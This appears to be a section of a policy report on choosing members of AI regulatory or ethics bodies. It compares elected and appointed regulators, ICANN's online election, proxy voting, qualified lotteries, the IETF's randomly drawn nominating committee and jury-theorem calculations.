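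Both powers depend on what voters know. Few people could say whether a regulator was right to approve a particular AI model, so a regulator's wish to please voters may make its decisions better or worse.

### Why a separate election can change policy

Voters already have some control over the regulators that an elected government appoints. If parties simply offered what the typical voter wanted, they would appoint the regulators that voter wanted too, and a separate election would change nothing. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, explain why it might. Their argument is about *bundling*, the packing of many issues into one vote:

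1. A voter has one vote for a government that will set taxes, run schools and also choose the regulator.
2. Most voters care more about the other issues, so they will not abandon a party they otherwise like because of a bad regulator.
3. People with a large stake in the regulated industry will.
4. A party can therefore gain votes by appointing a regulator who favours the industry, even if most voters would prefer a tougher one.
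5. In a separate election for the regulator, regulation is the only important issue, so a party's best chance of winning is to put up a candidate who favours consumers.

In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 voters want strict rules for AI, and the other 100, who work for AI companies or own their shares, want lenient ones. Only 20 of the 900 would switch parties over the issue, but 60 of the 100 would. A government that appoints a lenient regulator therefore gains 60 votes and loses 20. If voters elected the regulator separately, the strict candidate would win by 900 to 100. A small minority can thus get its way under appointment without bribing anyone, though campaign donations from the industry would push in the same direction.

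Besley and Coate tested the argument on electricity. In 1960, voters in 14 American states elected the commissioners who regulate utilities, and by 1997 the number of such states had fallen to 11. The main estimate, reported in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley, 2002), compares states that kept the same method throughout those years and adjusts for costs, population and economic conditions. Households paid about $60 a year less, at 1992 prices, in states with elected regulators. Those states were also less likely to pass changes in the utilities' costs on to customers.

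States that elect their regulators may differ from other states in ways the researchers could not measure, and only six states switched methods, too few for a good test of the effect of switching. A 1984 review had concluded that the method probably made little difference to the average customer, but the studies it covered mostly compared states at a single point in time. Later work on other industries is consistent with Besley and Coate's findings. For example, telephone rates were lower in states with elected commissioners, and the market value of life insurers doing business in California fell sharply after the state decided to elect its insurance commissioner.

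Low prices do not guarantee good regulation. Customers see their bills every month but think about the condition of the network mainly during power cuts. A power company takes decades to earn back what it spends on its network, and may spend less if it expects the regulator to hold prices down before every election. Credit agencies gave lower ratings to utilities in states with elected commissioners. Besley also reports more power cuts in those states between 1984 and 1997, though he calls this only suggestive evidence of lower investment.

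An elected AI regulator would face a similar temptation. Voters notice when a chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers, but not whether a developer has protected its most capable model against theft. The regulator would therefore probably be firm about chatbot advice and might neglect security. A separate election would not end bundling either, because a candidate for AI regulator could be strict about deepfakes and relaxed about catastrophic risks, and voters would have to accept or reject both positions together.

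### When officials pander

*Pandering* means choosing what is popular over what the official believes is right, in order to be re-elected. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), built a simple model of when it happens. An official makes one decision, may then face an election, and whoever holds the office afterwards makes another. Each decision is a choice between two actions, only one of which is right for the public. Three quantities drive the results:

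- *p* is the chance that the action most voters favour is the right one. It is at least 1/2, and lower for technical questions than for familiar ones.
- π is the chance that an official shares the public's interests. It is also at least 1/2. An official who does not share them wants the wrong action.
- δ is the value to the official of being in office for the second decision, divided by the value of getting her way on the first. If δ is above 1, she would rather keep the job than get her way.

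The official knows which action is right, but in the basic version the voters do not find out before the election, so they can judge her only by whether she did what they favoured. Doing what they favoured is weak evidence that she shares their interests, because an official who does would choose the right action, and the popular action is right more often than not. Voters therefore re-elect officials who make the popular choice.

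Officials can work this out too, so if δ is above 1, every official makes the popular choice, including the well-meaning one who knows it is a mistake. The first decision then simply follows the public's own guess. Because good and bad officials behave identically, voters can't tell them apart when they elect someone to make the second decision.

Suppose π is 0.7 and the question is whether a safety test is good enough for a company to release a model. Voters are only slightly better than chance at this, so *p* is 0.55. The table gives the expected number of right decisions out of two, with a more familiar question for comparison.

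| Who decides | Formula | Technical question (*p* = 0.55) | Familiar question (*p* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public, by referendum | 2*p* | 1.10 | 1.60 |
| An official who never faces election | 2π | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| An elected official, δ above 1 | *p* + π | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| An elected official, δ below 1 | π[1 + π + 2*p*(1 − π)] | 1.42 | 1.53 |

The pandering official's score is always the average of the public's and the unaccountable official's, so one of those two must score at least as well. The unaccountable official does so on the technical question and the public does so on the familiar one, which the public might as well decide for itself.

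An elected official who cares little about keeping the job does better than an unaccountable one, because she follows her own judgement and voters can replace her if they dislike the result. But on the technical question this advantage is very small. If she makes the popular choice, the probability that she shares the public's interests rises only from 70% to 74%. Voters would also dismiss an official who does share their interests 45% of the time, because she made the right choice when they favoured the wrong one.

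The gap widens if officials have to work to find the right answer. Maskin and Tirole show that an elected official has less reason to make the effort, because learning that the popular action is wrong does little for her if she would lose her job by acting on it. She has more reason to spend money on opinion polls. Maskin and Tirole conclude that technical decisions may be best left to judges or appointed officials.

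Elections do much better when the results of a decision come in quickly. Even an official who does not share voters' interests will do the right thing if the chance that voters learn before the election whether she was right exceeds 1/δ. If keeping the job is worth twice as much to her as getting her way, for example, a better than even chance is enough. When this condition is met, the expected score rises to 1 + π, or 1.70, which is higher than any score in the table.

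Some AI decisions would produce feedback quickly. If a regulator lets a company sell a faulty medical chatbot, complaints may arrive within weeks. But a decision that slightly raises the risk of a rare disaster might look fine for years, and an official who refused to take that risk could not show voters that she had prevented a disaster. Independent evaluators could help by publishing assessments of the regulator's decisions. Maskin and Tirole suggest that these evaluators should not be elected, since they might pander too.

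The model leaves out how the unaccountable official is chosen. It gives elected and unaccountable officials the same π, but studies of patronage suggest that a minister who appoints friends of the industry would lower the appointee's π. In the technical example, the appointed official does better than the pandering one as long as her π is above 0.625, which leaves limited room for a bad selector.

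An appointed official who hopes for another term, as members of the EU's scientific panel can, is also accountable to whoever selects her. A non-renewable term would remove the motive to pander to voters or to a selector. A regulator elected by the public to such a term would behave like the unaccountable official in the table.

Maskin and Tirole also favour unaccountable officials when a majority might do serious harm to a minority, such as by supporting a police system that often misidentifies members of one ethnic group. But they would leave the most important decisions to elected officials or the public, and give unaccountable officials less discretion. The decision whether to allow a very powerful AI model is both highly technical and important, so their advice gives reasons for leaving it to unaccountable officials and reasons for leaving it to elected officials or the public. A legislature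 could settle how much risk is acceptable and leave appointed experts to judge whether a model exceeds it.

### Treasurers and judges

The best evidence on competence comes from offices that some places fill by election and others by appointment. City treasurers in California are a good case because part of their skill can be measured by the interest rate the city pays on its debt. *Elected Versus Appointed Policymakers* (Whalley, 2010) compared the rates in 301 cities. After adjusting for income, education and other differences, cities with appointed treasurers paid 17 to 31% less to borrow.

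Because well-run cities might be more likely to appoint their treasurers, Whalley also used 36 referendums on whether to stop electing the treasurer, ten of which passed. Cities where the proposal barely passed should closely resemble those where it barely failed. Comparing them gave an estimated saving of 20 to 29%, close to the other estimate. The published version, *Elected versus Appointed Policy Makers* (2013), gives a range of 19 to 31%.

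Most of the saving came from refinancing, which takes skill and attention because it means replacing expensive old debt when interest rates fall. Appointed treasurers did not save money by selling new debt more cheaply, as they might have if elected treasurers had been rewarding financial firms for donations. An elected treasurer usually only has to live in the city and have no criminal record, whereas a council can hire from anywhere and often gets someone with a master's degree in business or public policy. As a check, Whalley looked at city clerks, who do not manage debt, and found no clear saving from appointing them after accounting for other differences between the cities. He warns against applying the result to less technical jobs.

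Judges' performance is harder to measure. Choi, Gulati and Posner (2007), in *Professionals or Politicians*, studied 408 judges on the states' highest courts and 27,596 of their majority opinions from 1998 to 2000. They expected appointed judges to be better. Courts elsewhere cited appointed judges' opinions more often, which suggests higher quality, but elected judges wrote more opinions. The two groups showed no clear difference in their willingness to disagree with judges of their own party.

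Whether appointed or elected judges did more useful work overall depends on the method of comparison. In the raw figures, other courts cited a year's work by an appointed judge 15.0 times on average, compared with 11.3 times for a judge chosen in a partisan election. After the researchers adjusted for differences between states and judges, elected judges scored higher. They suggest that elected judges behave like politicians, who want to serve many local people adequately, and appointed judges like professionals, who want other lawyers to admire their work.

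The Daily Princetonian's *Appointed judges more effective, U. research finds* (2013) describes a study less favourable to elections. Matias Iaryczower, Garrett Lewis and Matthew Shum analysed almost 6,000 rulings in criminal cases from 1995 to 1998 and concluded that appointed judges had better information, changed their minds more readily and made fewer mistakes. Because there is no list of correct rulings, the researchers inferred the mistakes from a statistical model of how judges vote, so the finding depends on the model's accuracy.

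All these comparisons are between judges in different groups of states. *Reducing Partisanship in Judicial Elections Can Improve Judge Quality* (Ash and MacLeod, 2016, revised 2021) instead uses changes in state law between 1947 and 1994. After a reform, judges chosen under the old and new rules sat on the same court at the same time, with similar work and the same pressure to keep their seats. Any difference between them should therefore come from how they were chosen, not from that pressure. Ash and MacLeod ranked the judges on each court by how often later judges cited their opinions with approval. Where lawyers' associations had also rated the judges, the two measures tended to agree.

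Seven states replaced partisan elections with *merit selection*, in which a commission of experts nominates candidates for the governor to appoint. Judges chosen this way ranked higher than the earlier ones. Judges also ranked higher in the three states that kept elections but took party labels off the ballot, partly because they got more important cases. In the five states that moved from nonpartisan elections to merit selection, Ash and MacLeod found no difference, though the estimate is imprecise. In an earlier version of their work, *The Performance of Elected Officials* (2016), they had found merit selection better than nonpartisan elections.

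Party labels on the ballot may therefore do more harm than the election itself. Ash and MacLeod cite research by Claire Lim and James Snyder, who found that voters took account of lawyers' associations' ratings of judicial candidates in nonpartisan elections but went by party when the ballot showed it. If a country elected an AI regulator, it would make sense to leave parties off the ballot and publish independent ratings of the candidates' expertise. However, AI has no equivalent of the lawyers' associations, and many people who could rate the candidates have ties to the industry.

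There is less agreement about whether the threat of losing office makes officials perform better. Ash and MacLeod (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Public Service*, found that judges' work got worse when they were up for election, perhaps because campaigning took up their time. Choi and colleagues found that judges wrote fewer and lower-quality opinions in election years, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The risk of defeat also varies with the type of election. Between 1980 and 1994, voters removed 8.3% of all state supreme court judges who sought another term, but 18.8% of those in partisan elections.

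Elected officials served the public better than appointed ones in the electricity study and worse in the treasurer study, but the two jobs differ. A regulator who sets prices has to choose between customers and shareholders, and an election helps to put her on the customers' side. A city treasurer mainly needs skill, since nobody in the city wants to pay too much interest. An AI regulator has to be both skilled and on the public's side, and none of these studies shows how much skill a country should give up to get a regulator on its side. The studies also all come from one country and cover old professions in which an appointing official can check a candidate's record fairly easily. Candidates for a new AI agency would have less of a record to check, so the advantage of appointment could be smaller.

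### ICANN's online election

A national election can use an existing list of voters, but a global AI body would have to make one. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain name system, tried this in 2000. It had promised internet users a say in choosing its board, so it let them elect five of its 19 directors, one from each region of the world.

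Anyone aged 16 or over with an email address and a postal address could join as a voter for free. ICANN posted each person a code, which they had to enter online to confirm their membership. This made it harder to vote twice, but people with unreliable post could lose their vote. A committee nominated some candidates, and others could get on the ballot by collecting enough support from members.

About 158,000 people registered, far more than ICANN had expected, which strained its computers. Around 76,000 confirmed their membership, and 34,035 voted that October, about one in five of those who had registered. The internet had several hundred million users at the time, so fewer than one in 5,000 of them voted.

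| Region | Votes cast | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | 17,745 | Masanobu Katoh, an executive at Fujitsu |
| Europe | 11,309 | Andy Müller-Maguhn, of the German hacker group Chaos Computer Club |
| North America | 3,449 | Karl Auerbach, an engineer and critic of ICANN |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1,402 | Ivan Moura Campos, a Brazilian computer scientist |
| Africa | 130 | Nii Quaynor, a Ghanaian internet pioneer |

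Because every region had one seat, a vote in Africa carried as much weight as about 136 votes in Asia and the Pacific. Anyone who could persuade 66 people to vote the same way could have decided the African seat.

Many complaints of capture concerned the larger regions. Companies and industry groups in Japan urged people to register, the magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a campaign in Germany, and the winners in both regions came from those countries. Campaigns normally try to get their supporters to vote, though critics saw these drives as nationalism or as companies turning out their staff. In a national election, campaigns can only mobilise people who are already on the roll, whereas in ICANN's they largely determined who was on it.

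Two of the winners, Müller-Maguhn and Auerbach, were outsiders who got on the ballot through members' support rather than the nominating committee. When ICANN tried to restrict Auerbach's access to its corporate records, he sued, and he won in 2002. A director chosen by the rest of the board would have been much less likely to sue. The election produced some of the independence that an oversight body inside an AI company needs, even though its voters could not plausibly claim to speak for the world's internet users.

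ICANN never repeated the vote. In 2001, a committee led by former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt recommended that only domain name holders should vote, which would have given ICANN a list of voters it could check. The board instead dropped direct elections, and the five elected directors left in 2003. A nominating committee drawn mostly from ICANN's constituent groups now chooses eight directors. Since 2010, organisations of internet users have chosen one.

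### Handing a vote to someone else

*Proxy voting* lets people hand their vote to someone they trust, as shareholders have long done at company meetings. In a version called *liquid democracy*, a voter can choose different proxies for different subjects, take the vote back at any time, and let the proxy pass it on to somebody else. For example, a nurse who knew nothing about AI could give her vote to a colleague who followed medical AI, and the colleague could pass both their votes to a researcher.

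Letting voters name proxies would answer part of the objection that voters know too little, because it is usually easier to name a sensible acquaintance than to judge 40 candidates for a technical board. Proxies might also have raised turnout in ICANN's election, since about 42,000 people confirmed their membership and then did not vote, but they would not have helped the millions who had never heard of the election.

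Whether proxies improve the result depends on how many there are and how well voters would do alone. Suppose 99 people must choose between two candidates, one of whom is better, and that everyone's mistakes are independent:

| How they vote | Chance of choosing the better candidate |
|---|---|
| Directly, each right 60% of the time | 98% |
| Directly, each guessing | 50% |
| All through one expert who is right 80% of the time | 80% |
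| Through nine such experts with 11 votes each | 98% |

When voters are right 60% of the time, giving every vote to one expert makes the result worse, even though the expert is more accurate than any of them, because a crowd's separate mistakes tend to cancel out. When voters are only guessing, either kind of proxy is a large improvement. But the nine experts perform this well only if they make different mistakes. Nine AI researchers who trained at the same few universities and worked for the same few companies might all prefer the same wrong candidate.

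Delegated votes tend to concentrate among a few people. From 2010, Germany's Pirate Party let its members debate and vote on proposals through an online liquid democracy system, and a few members collected large numbers of proxies. One of the most powerful was a linguistics professor who held no party office. Nobody had done anything wrong, and members could take their votes back at any time, but many people who delegate a vote probably do so because they do not want to keep checking how someone uses it.

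Proxies also make secret ballots difficult. People need to see how their proxy voted to decide whether to keep them, but a proxy who votes in public is open to pressure. An employee of an AI company who held 500 votes might hesitate to use them against the company's preferred candidate. A body could cap the number of votes each proxy holds, which would limit what a company could gain by winning over any one proxy. It could also make proxies declare their ties to industry, as the EU requires of its panel members.

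### Who could vote for an AI body

The national public has the strongest claim to choose a country's AI regulator, because everyone has to live under its rules. A government could add the post to an existing election, which would cost little and bring a higher turnout than a separate vote. But the post would then be at the bottom of a long ballot, where voters would probably give the candidates little attention and Manin's principle of distinction would apply especially strongly.

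For a body inside a company, the users are an obvious alternative electorate. In 2009, Facebook gave its users a vote on changes to its policies, but promised to follow the result only if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 it asked them whether to end the system. About 88% of voters opposed ending it, but only about 670,000 of more than a billion users voted, far short of the roughly 300 million required, and Facebook ended the system. A company that runs the vote also controls the voter list and the turnout rule, and in this case the rule left the final decision with Facebook.

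AI also affects people who do not use it. An AI system may reject a job application from someone who has never used the system or heard of the company that made it. Nobody keeps a list of such people, so an organisation such as a trade union would probably have to vote on their behalf. Governments can vote too, as they do when they elect the officers of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

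AI researchers would know the candidates far better than the public does. The electorate could be the members of a scientific society or everyone who had published at certain conferences. But most new AI PhDs go into industry, and people who work for AI companies might prefer candidates who would be lenient with those companies. An election by researchers could therefore reproduce the conflicts of interest in the candidate pool, or make them worse.

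How much worse this gets depends on the voting rule. Suppose that 60% of the researchers work in industry, all of them vote for industry candidates, and 15 seats are open. If each voter has 15 votes and the candidates with the most votes win, industry candidates can win every seat. Under a proportional system, they would win about nine. A system such as the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates, guarantees a seat to any united group with more than one-sixteenth (6.25%) of the votes. That protects independent researchers, but it also lets a single company win a seat if enough of its employees are in the electorate.

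Low turnout makes it easier for one company's employees to win a seat. If only 10,000 of 100,000 eligible researchers voted, 700 employees would be enough. A limit on members from any one employer, like the UN panel's limit of two per affiliation, would stop the company from filling several seats with its own staff, but its employees could still vote together for a professor sympathetic to the company.

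A body could divide its seats among several electorates, such as five for the public, five for researchers and five for groups that AI particularly affects. No single electorate could then fill a majority of the board. But someone would have to decide on the division before anybody voted, and each group could make a reasonable case for more seats. ICANN's founders had to make this kind of choice when they gave every region one seat.

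## Lotteries among qualified experts and lottery-chosen selectors

A plain lottery prevents favouritism but ignores skill. Two mixed methods are meant to take some account of skill. In a *qualified lottery*, candidates must first pass a test of competence or independence, and a draw among those who pass fills the seats. In the other method, a draw picks the selectors, who then choose the members on merit. Since nobody knows beforehand who the selectors will be, it is hard to pack the group or win it over early.

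### Drawing from a vetted list

The University of Basel adopted a qualified lottery for professors in 1718 because influential families and corruption had compromised its appointments. *How to prevent leadership hubris*, by Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, describes the procedure, known as "selection from three". The university's governing body examined the candidates' qualifications and decided who was eligible. If two or three people were eligible, one was chosen by draw. If there were more, a draw divided the professors into three groups, and each group proposed one candidate by secret vote. A second draw then chose among the three candidates, so a family that controlled one group would still lose about two times in three.

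The lottery could help only candidates who reached the final draw. Leonhard Euler, later one of the greatest mathematicians, applied for Basel's chair of physics at 19. The university left him out of the final draw, and he took a post in Saint Petersburg.

Conti and Seele, in *The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies*, propose "qualified informed lotteries" for the ethics boards that advise companies and public bodies on AI. Their two-step model combines a draw for the board's seats with a deliberative process, like that of a citizens' assembly, that includes people with a stake in the technology. They aim to prevent *ethicswashing*, the use of ethical principles and committees as a façade with no real action behind it. They argue that earlier remedies relied too much on experts and worked from the top down, although the problem runs through the whole industry. Under a lottery,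 a company would find it harder to fill its board with harmless members, and lobbyists would not know whom to cultivate until after the draw.

In 2019, Google closed an external advisory council about a week after announcing it, because of protests over particular members. Schuett, in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, counts the council among the field's failures. Choosing the members by lottery might have spared Google some embarrassment, since nobody could have accused it of hand-picking them, though critics could still have asked how they got into the pool. A board chosen by lottery would also depend on the company for money and information, as existing company boards do.

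Switzerland considered a qualified lottery for its highest judges, whom parliament elects. Under a popular initiative, an expert committee appointed by the government would have vetted the candidates, and judges would have been drawn by lot from those it approved. Frey, Osterloh and Rost (2021), in *Die Rationalität des qualifizierten Losverfahrens*, argued that this would make it easier to find excellent judges and give them more democratic legitimacy. About 68% of voters rejected the initiative in November 2021. Osterloh and Frey (2022) regretted the result in *Wie wichtig sind Manager für den Firmenerfolg*.

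### Evidence from leaders and research grants

Berger and colleagues tested whether leaders behave better when chance plays a part in their selection. They expected ordinary competition to encourage *hubris*, which they define as the abuse of power by overconfident people. Overconfident people often gain power, and winning a contest confirms their belief that they are exceptional. Someone who knows that luck helped them win power has less reason to feel entitled.

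*Randomly selecting leaders could prove to be a remedy for hubris* (2020) reports a computerised laboratory experiment in which group leaders were appointed by competition, by lottery, or by a combination of the two modelled on Basel's. The experiment measured how far leaders used their power for themselves at the group's expense, with real money at stake. It found that overconfident leaders chosen partly by lot abused their power less than overconfident leaders who had won a competition, and led no less effectively.

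Leaders in the laboratory held power for minutes, but a regulator may hold it for years, and the effect of being chosen by lottery could fade in that time. The experiment also studied individual leaders, whereas a member of a 15-seat board has 14 colleagues to restrain her. The result is therefore more relevant to choosing the head of an AI agency than to filling an advisory panel.

Lotteries may also change who applies. The University of Zurich's *Publikationsverzeichnis* (2024) lists a second experiment by Berger, Osterloh and Rost, *Focal random selection closes the gender gap in competitiveness*. "Focal random selection" is another name for a qualified lottery. The result in the title may occur because losing a draw reflects little on a person's ability, which makes the prospect of rejection less discouraging. If this carries over to real posts, a qualified lottery could lead more women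 to apply for seats on an AI body.

The broader argument for qualified lotteries is that selectors often cannot tell good candidates apart. *The rationality of qualified lotteries* (Frey, Osterloh and Rost, 2023) argues that a draw can then improve decisions by increasing diversity, spreading risk, and reducing bias and random error.

Several research funders act on this idea. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery to award its small Explorer grants since 2013. Reviewers check that each proposal is workable and might transform its field, and the council then draws the winners from those that pass. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when its reviewers cannot separate proposals close to the cut-off.

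The Swiss version suits an AI body better if reviewers can identify a few outstanding candidates but cannot rank the rest. Those few would be appointed directly, and a lottery among the others would fill the remaining seats. However, there is little evidence on whether projects chosen by lottery turn out better or worse than those chosen by reviewers. A funder can also tolerate mistakes more easily than an AI body can, because a poor project wastes one grant, while a poor regulator may be in office for years.

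### The internet engineers' nominating committee

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open organisation that writes many of the internet's technical standards, has used lottery-chosen selectors since the early 1990s. Each year it draws ten voting members by lot for a nominating committee (NomCom), which picks people for the IETF's leadership. The 2026–27 committee had to fill seven seats on the steering group, six on the Internet Architecture Board and one on a trust, according to the IETF's *NomCom 2026–2027*.

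Under the rules set out by Duke (2023), in *Nominating Committee Eligibility*, people can enter the pool by any of three routes:

- They have attended at least three of the last five IETF meetings, in person or online.
- They have chaired a working group, or served as its secretary, in the last three years.
- They have written or edited at least two of the IETF's published documents in the last five years.

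Sitting leaders cannot volunteer, so they cannot help choose their successors. Many seek another term, so the rule also keeps them from judging their own performance.

In the mid-1990s a member of the clergy drew the names on slips of paper, as BTW Media's *The NomCom lottery and the insider pool* recounts. The current method, which Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, describes, lets anyone check the result:

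1. The committee's chair publishes a numbered list of volunteers and names several public lotteries that have not yet taken place.
2. After those lotteries, the chair joins the winning numbers into one string of text.
3. A *hash function*, a formula that scrambles text into a fixed-length number, turns the string into a very large number. Adding a counter to the string produces a new number for each pick.
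4. The chair divides the first large number by the number of volunteers. The remainder plus one is the list position of the first person chosen. The chair repeats this with the next large number and one fewer volunteer, and so on.

In July 2026 the chair used lotteries from New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia to draw from 168 names. The first pick was number 21 on the list, an engineer at Telefónica. Anyone with a laptop could repeat the calculation, and nobody challenged the result.

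If the winning numbers come out while people can still change the list, someone could work out which change would favour them, because removing a single name alters the later picks. In 2025 the chair, Overeinder, responded to feedback by moving all the lottery dates to after the deadline for challenges (*NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process*, 2025). Eastlake recommends leaving doubtful names on the list and skipping them if the draw picks them.

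No more than two members may share an employer. According to the IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026), four of the first ten people drawn in 2026 worked for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The chair took the first two and passed over the others because of the limit. Large companies supply many of the volunteers. The IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025) lists 192 people, 30 of whom named Huawei as their employer. Without the limit, a company with that share of the pool would win three or more of the ten seats in about one draw in five.

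Duke calculated how many volunteers an organisation would need to capture the committee. With 300 genuine volunteers and no limit per employer, it would need 365 of its own for a better than even chance of six seats. With the limit, at least three organisations would have to work together, and Duke estimates they would need 771 between them. This looks too high, because about 570 would be enough if the chair skips surplus names in the order of the draw, as the rules require. Either way, a surge of unfamiliar names would probably attract attention.

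But online attendance makes such an attack much cheaper. To be eligible, a volunteer once had to make three trips of about five days each, but now only has to log in to three meetings over at least eight months. One person could also register under several names. The IETF accepted this risk because the old rule excluded people who could not afford to travel, and because a larger pool of genuine volunteers makes capture harder.

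After the draw, the ten members use their judgement to choose candidates. Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood set out the procedure in *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process*. Each leadership body describes the expertise it needs, and anyone in the community can nominate candidates, including themselves. The committee collects confidential feedback, interviews candidates and proposes one person for each seat, but its members cannot choose themselves.

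A second body must then confirm each choice. The Architecture Board reviews candidates for the steering group, and the trustees of the Internet Society, a related non-profit, review candidates for the Architecture Board. Either body can reject a candidate but cannot name a replacement, so the nominating committee has to propose someone else. This is a useful check on odd choices by a randomly drawn committee, though most of the people who confirm the steering group were themselves chosen by earlier nominating committees.

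The process is slow. According to the IETF's *NomCom 2026* (2026), the call for volunteers went out in May 2026, and the new leaders take office in March 2027. The work also favours people whose employers pay for their time. BTW Media cites a 2021 survey in which 30% of respondents said their job required them to take part in the IETF and another 48% said their job allowed it.

A government could fill the 15 seats on an AI body in much the same way. It could draw ten selectors by lot from a broad pool of researchers, engineers, lawyers and auditors, let them choose the members, and ask parliament to confirm each one. The selectors would need to recognise a good regulator but would not need to be able to do the job themselves. The pool would be the hardest part to copy, because the IETF has decades of attendance records for a community whose members largely know one another. The nearest equivalent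 in AI might be a list of authors at major conferences, which would include many employees of AI companies and leave out most lawyers.

Venice used an even more elaborate mixture of lot and judgement to choose its doge, the head of the republic. From 1268, the Great Council drew 30 of its members by lot and reduced them to nine by a second draw. The nine elected 40, a draw reduced the 40 to 12, and the 12 elected 25. Another draw reduced the 25 to nine, who elected 45, and a last draw reduced those to 11. The 11 elected the 41 people who chose the doge. The repeated draws made it hard to bribe the electors in advance. Berger and colleagues cite research contrasting Venice's long stability with the civil wars of Genoa, which adopted partly random selection much later. The two cities also differed in other ways, and every stage in Venice drew on the same closed group of noble families.

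### What chance costs in competence

A drawn board will usually be less skilled than one made up of the best candidates, but a group's accuracy can fall by much less than that of its members. The *Condorcet jury theorem*, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, shows why. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. If each member is right with the same probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the chance that a majority of 15 is right is:

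P = Σ C(15, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(15 − *k*), summed over *k* = 8 to 15

If *p* is above one half, the group is more reliable than any one member, and adding members takes its accuracy towards 100%. With 15 members, the majority is right about 79% of the time if each member is right 60% of the time, 95% if each is right 70% of the time, and 99.6% if each is right 80% of the time. If a draw produced members who were right 70% of the time instead of 80%, the board's accuracy would fall by less than five percentage points. If they were right only 60% of the time, it would fall by another 16 points.

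If members are right less than half the time, the theorem works in reverse. When each member is right 40% of the time, the majority of 15 is right only about 21% of the time, and a larger board would do worse. This could happen on a technical question where the obvious answer is wrong. An entry test is therefore most useful for keeping out people who would do worse than chance, which is easier than identifying the 15 best.

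Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, stresses that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer and that all the members want to find it. A decision about how much risk to accept may have no correct answer, unlike an estimate of the risk. An employee who wants her company's model approved does not share the aim of finding the correct answer, however expert she is.

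Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Board members read the same papers, attend the same briefings and talk to one another. Suppose that on some questions all 15 rely on a single source, such as a developer's own safety test, and vote together. On those questions the board is only as accurate as one member. On the rest they judge independently. The table shows how often the majority is right overall:

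| Accuracy of each member | No shared source | Shared source on a quarter of questions | Shared source on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79% | 74% | 69% |
| 70% | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| 80% | 99.6% | 95% | 90% |

Members who are right 80% of the time but rely on a shared source for half the questions do worse than independent members who are right 70% of the time. A lottery could therefore make a board more accurate by breaking up a group of like-minded members, even if it lowered the board's average skill. This requires a pool that contains people who think differently.

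Discussion can improve or worsen a group's decision. Strnad draws on work by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, who studied what happens when people share evidence before they vote. If one striking piece of evidence spreads and the rest does not, it can outweigh what the other members know. If everyone hears all the evidence and weighs it well, the group makes the best possible decision. A chair who asks members to write down their judgements before the discussion would preserve some of their independence.

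### Can diversity beat ability?

Some supporters of lotteries make a bolder argument, that a varied group can outperform a group of the most able people. They rely mainly on a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In its computer simulation, problem solvers searched a ring of 2,000 random numbers for the highest one, each using its own rule for where to look next. When one got stuck, another continued from there. Ten solvers picked at random did slightly better than the ten with the best individual results, because the best tended to use similar rules and got stuck in the same places.

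Hong and Page also proved that, under two assumptions, a big group picked at random from a large enough pool will almost certainly outperform an equally big group of the pool's best individuals. The assumptions are that no single solver always finds the best answer, and that whenever a solution falls short of the best, somebody in the pool can improve it. Landemore has used this result to argue for choosing representatives by lot.

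The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem has almost no bearing on real groups because its assumptions guarantee the result. A big enough random group includes every type of solver, so somebody can always take the next step. The pool is so large that the group of the best solvers consists of copies of one solver, who all get stuck in the same place. Thompson also found errors in the mathematics and argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness more than those of diversity.

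Later simulations by Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on the problem. When the numbers followed more of a pattern, so that a rule that worked in one place tended to work elsewhere, groups of the best solvers could outperform random ones. Checking the statistics of a safety test is probably a problem of this kind, since someone who has done it well before is likely to do it well again. Variety may help more in imagining how people might misuse a new model. This weakens the case for giving all 15 seats on a technical board to the 15 highest scorers on an entry test, but it doesn't justify dropping the test.

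### Power over the entry test

The more people pass the test, the more a qualified lottery leaves to chance. Suppose 400 experts want the 15 seats and their competence is normally distributed. The table gives the average competence of the members, in standard deviations above the average expert. Scores on the "rough" test have a correlation of only 0.5 with competence.

| Experts who pass | Chance of a seat for each | Competence, perfect test | Competence, rough test |
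|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 2.17 | 1.08 |
| 60 | 25% | 1.55 | 0.77 |
| 200 | 7.5% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 3.75% | 0 | 0 |

If only 15 candidates pass the test, whoever runs it has appointed the board and the draw changes nothing. Letting 60 pass lets the draw affect who serves, but makes the board less competent. This loss shrinks as the test becomes less reliable, from 0.62 standard deviations with a perfect test to half that with a rough one.

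But even when 60 people pass, the testers keep a lot of power. If 45 of the 60 had ties to AI companies, people with such ties would get a majority in more than 99% of draws. If the government instead drew from all 400 experts and 60% of them had ties, that would happen in 79% of draws. The draw from the 60 would be fair to everyone on the list, which could make the bias harder to notice. A company that ran the test for its own ethics board could also exclude its most awkward critics and still advertise the board as randomly chosen.

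Countable criteria leave the testers less discretion. The IETF's staff only check attendance, posts held and documents written, so they can hardly exclude a critic who qualifies. But attendance measures commitment better than ability, and anyone can attend by logging in. Basel's governing body could consider the quality of a candidate's work, which is a better guide to competence, but this let it turn down Euler. An AI body that judged quality could limit the testers' power by publishing its reasons for each rejection and allowing appeals to people who had no part in the first decision.

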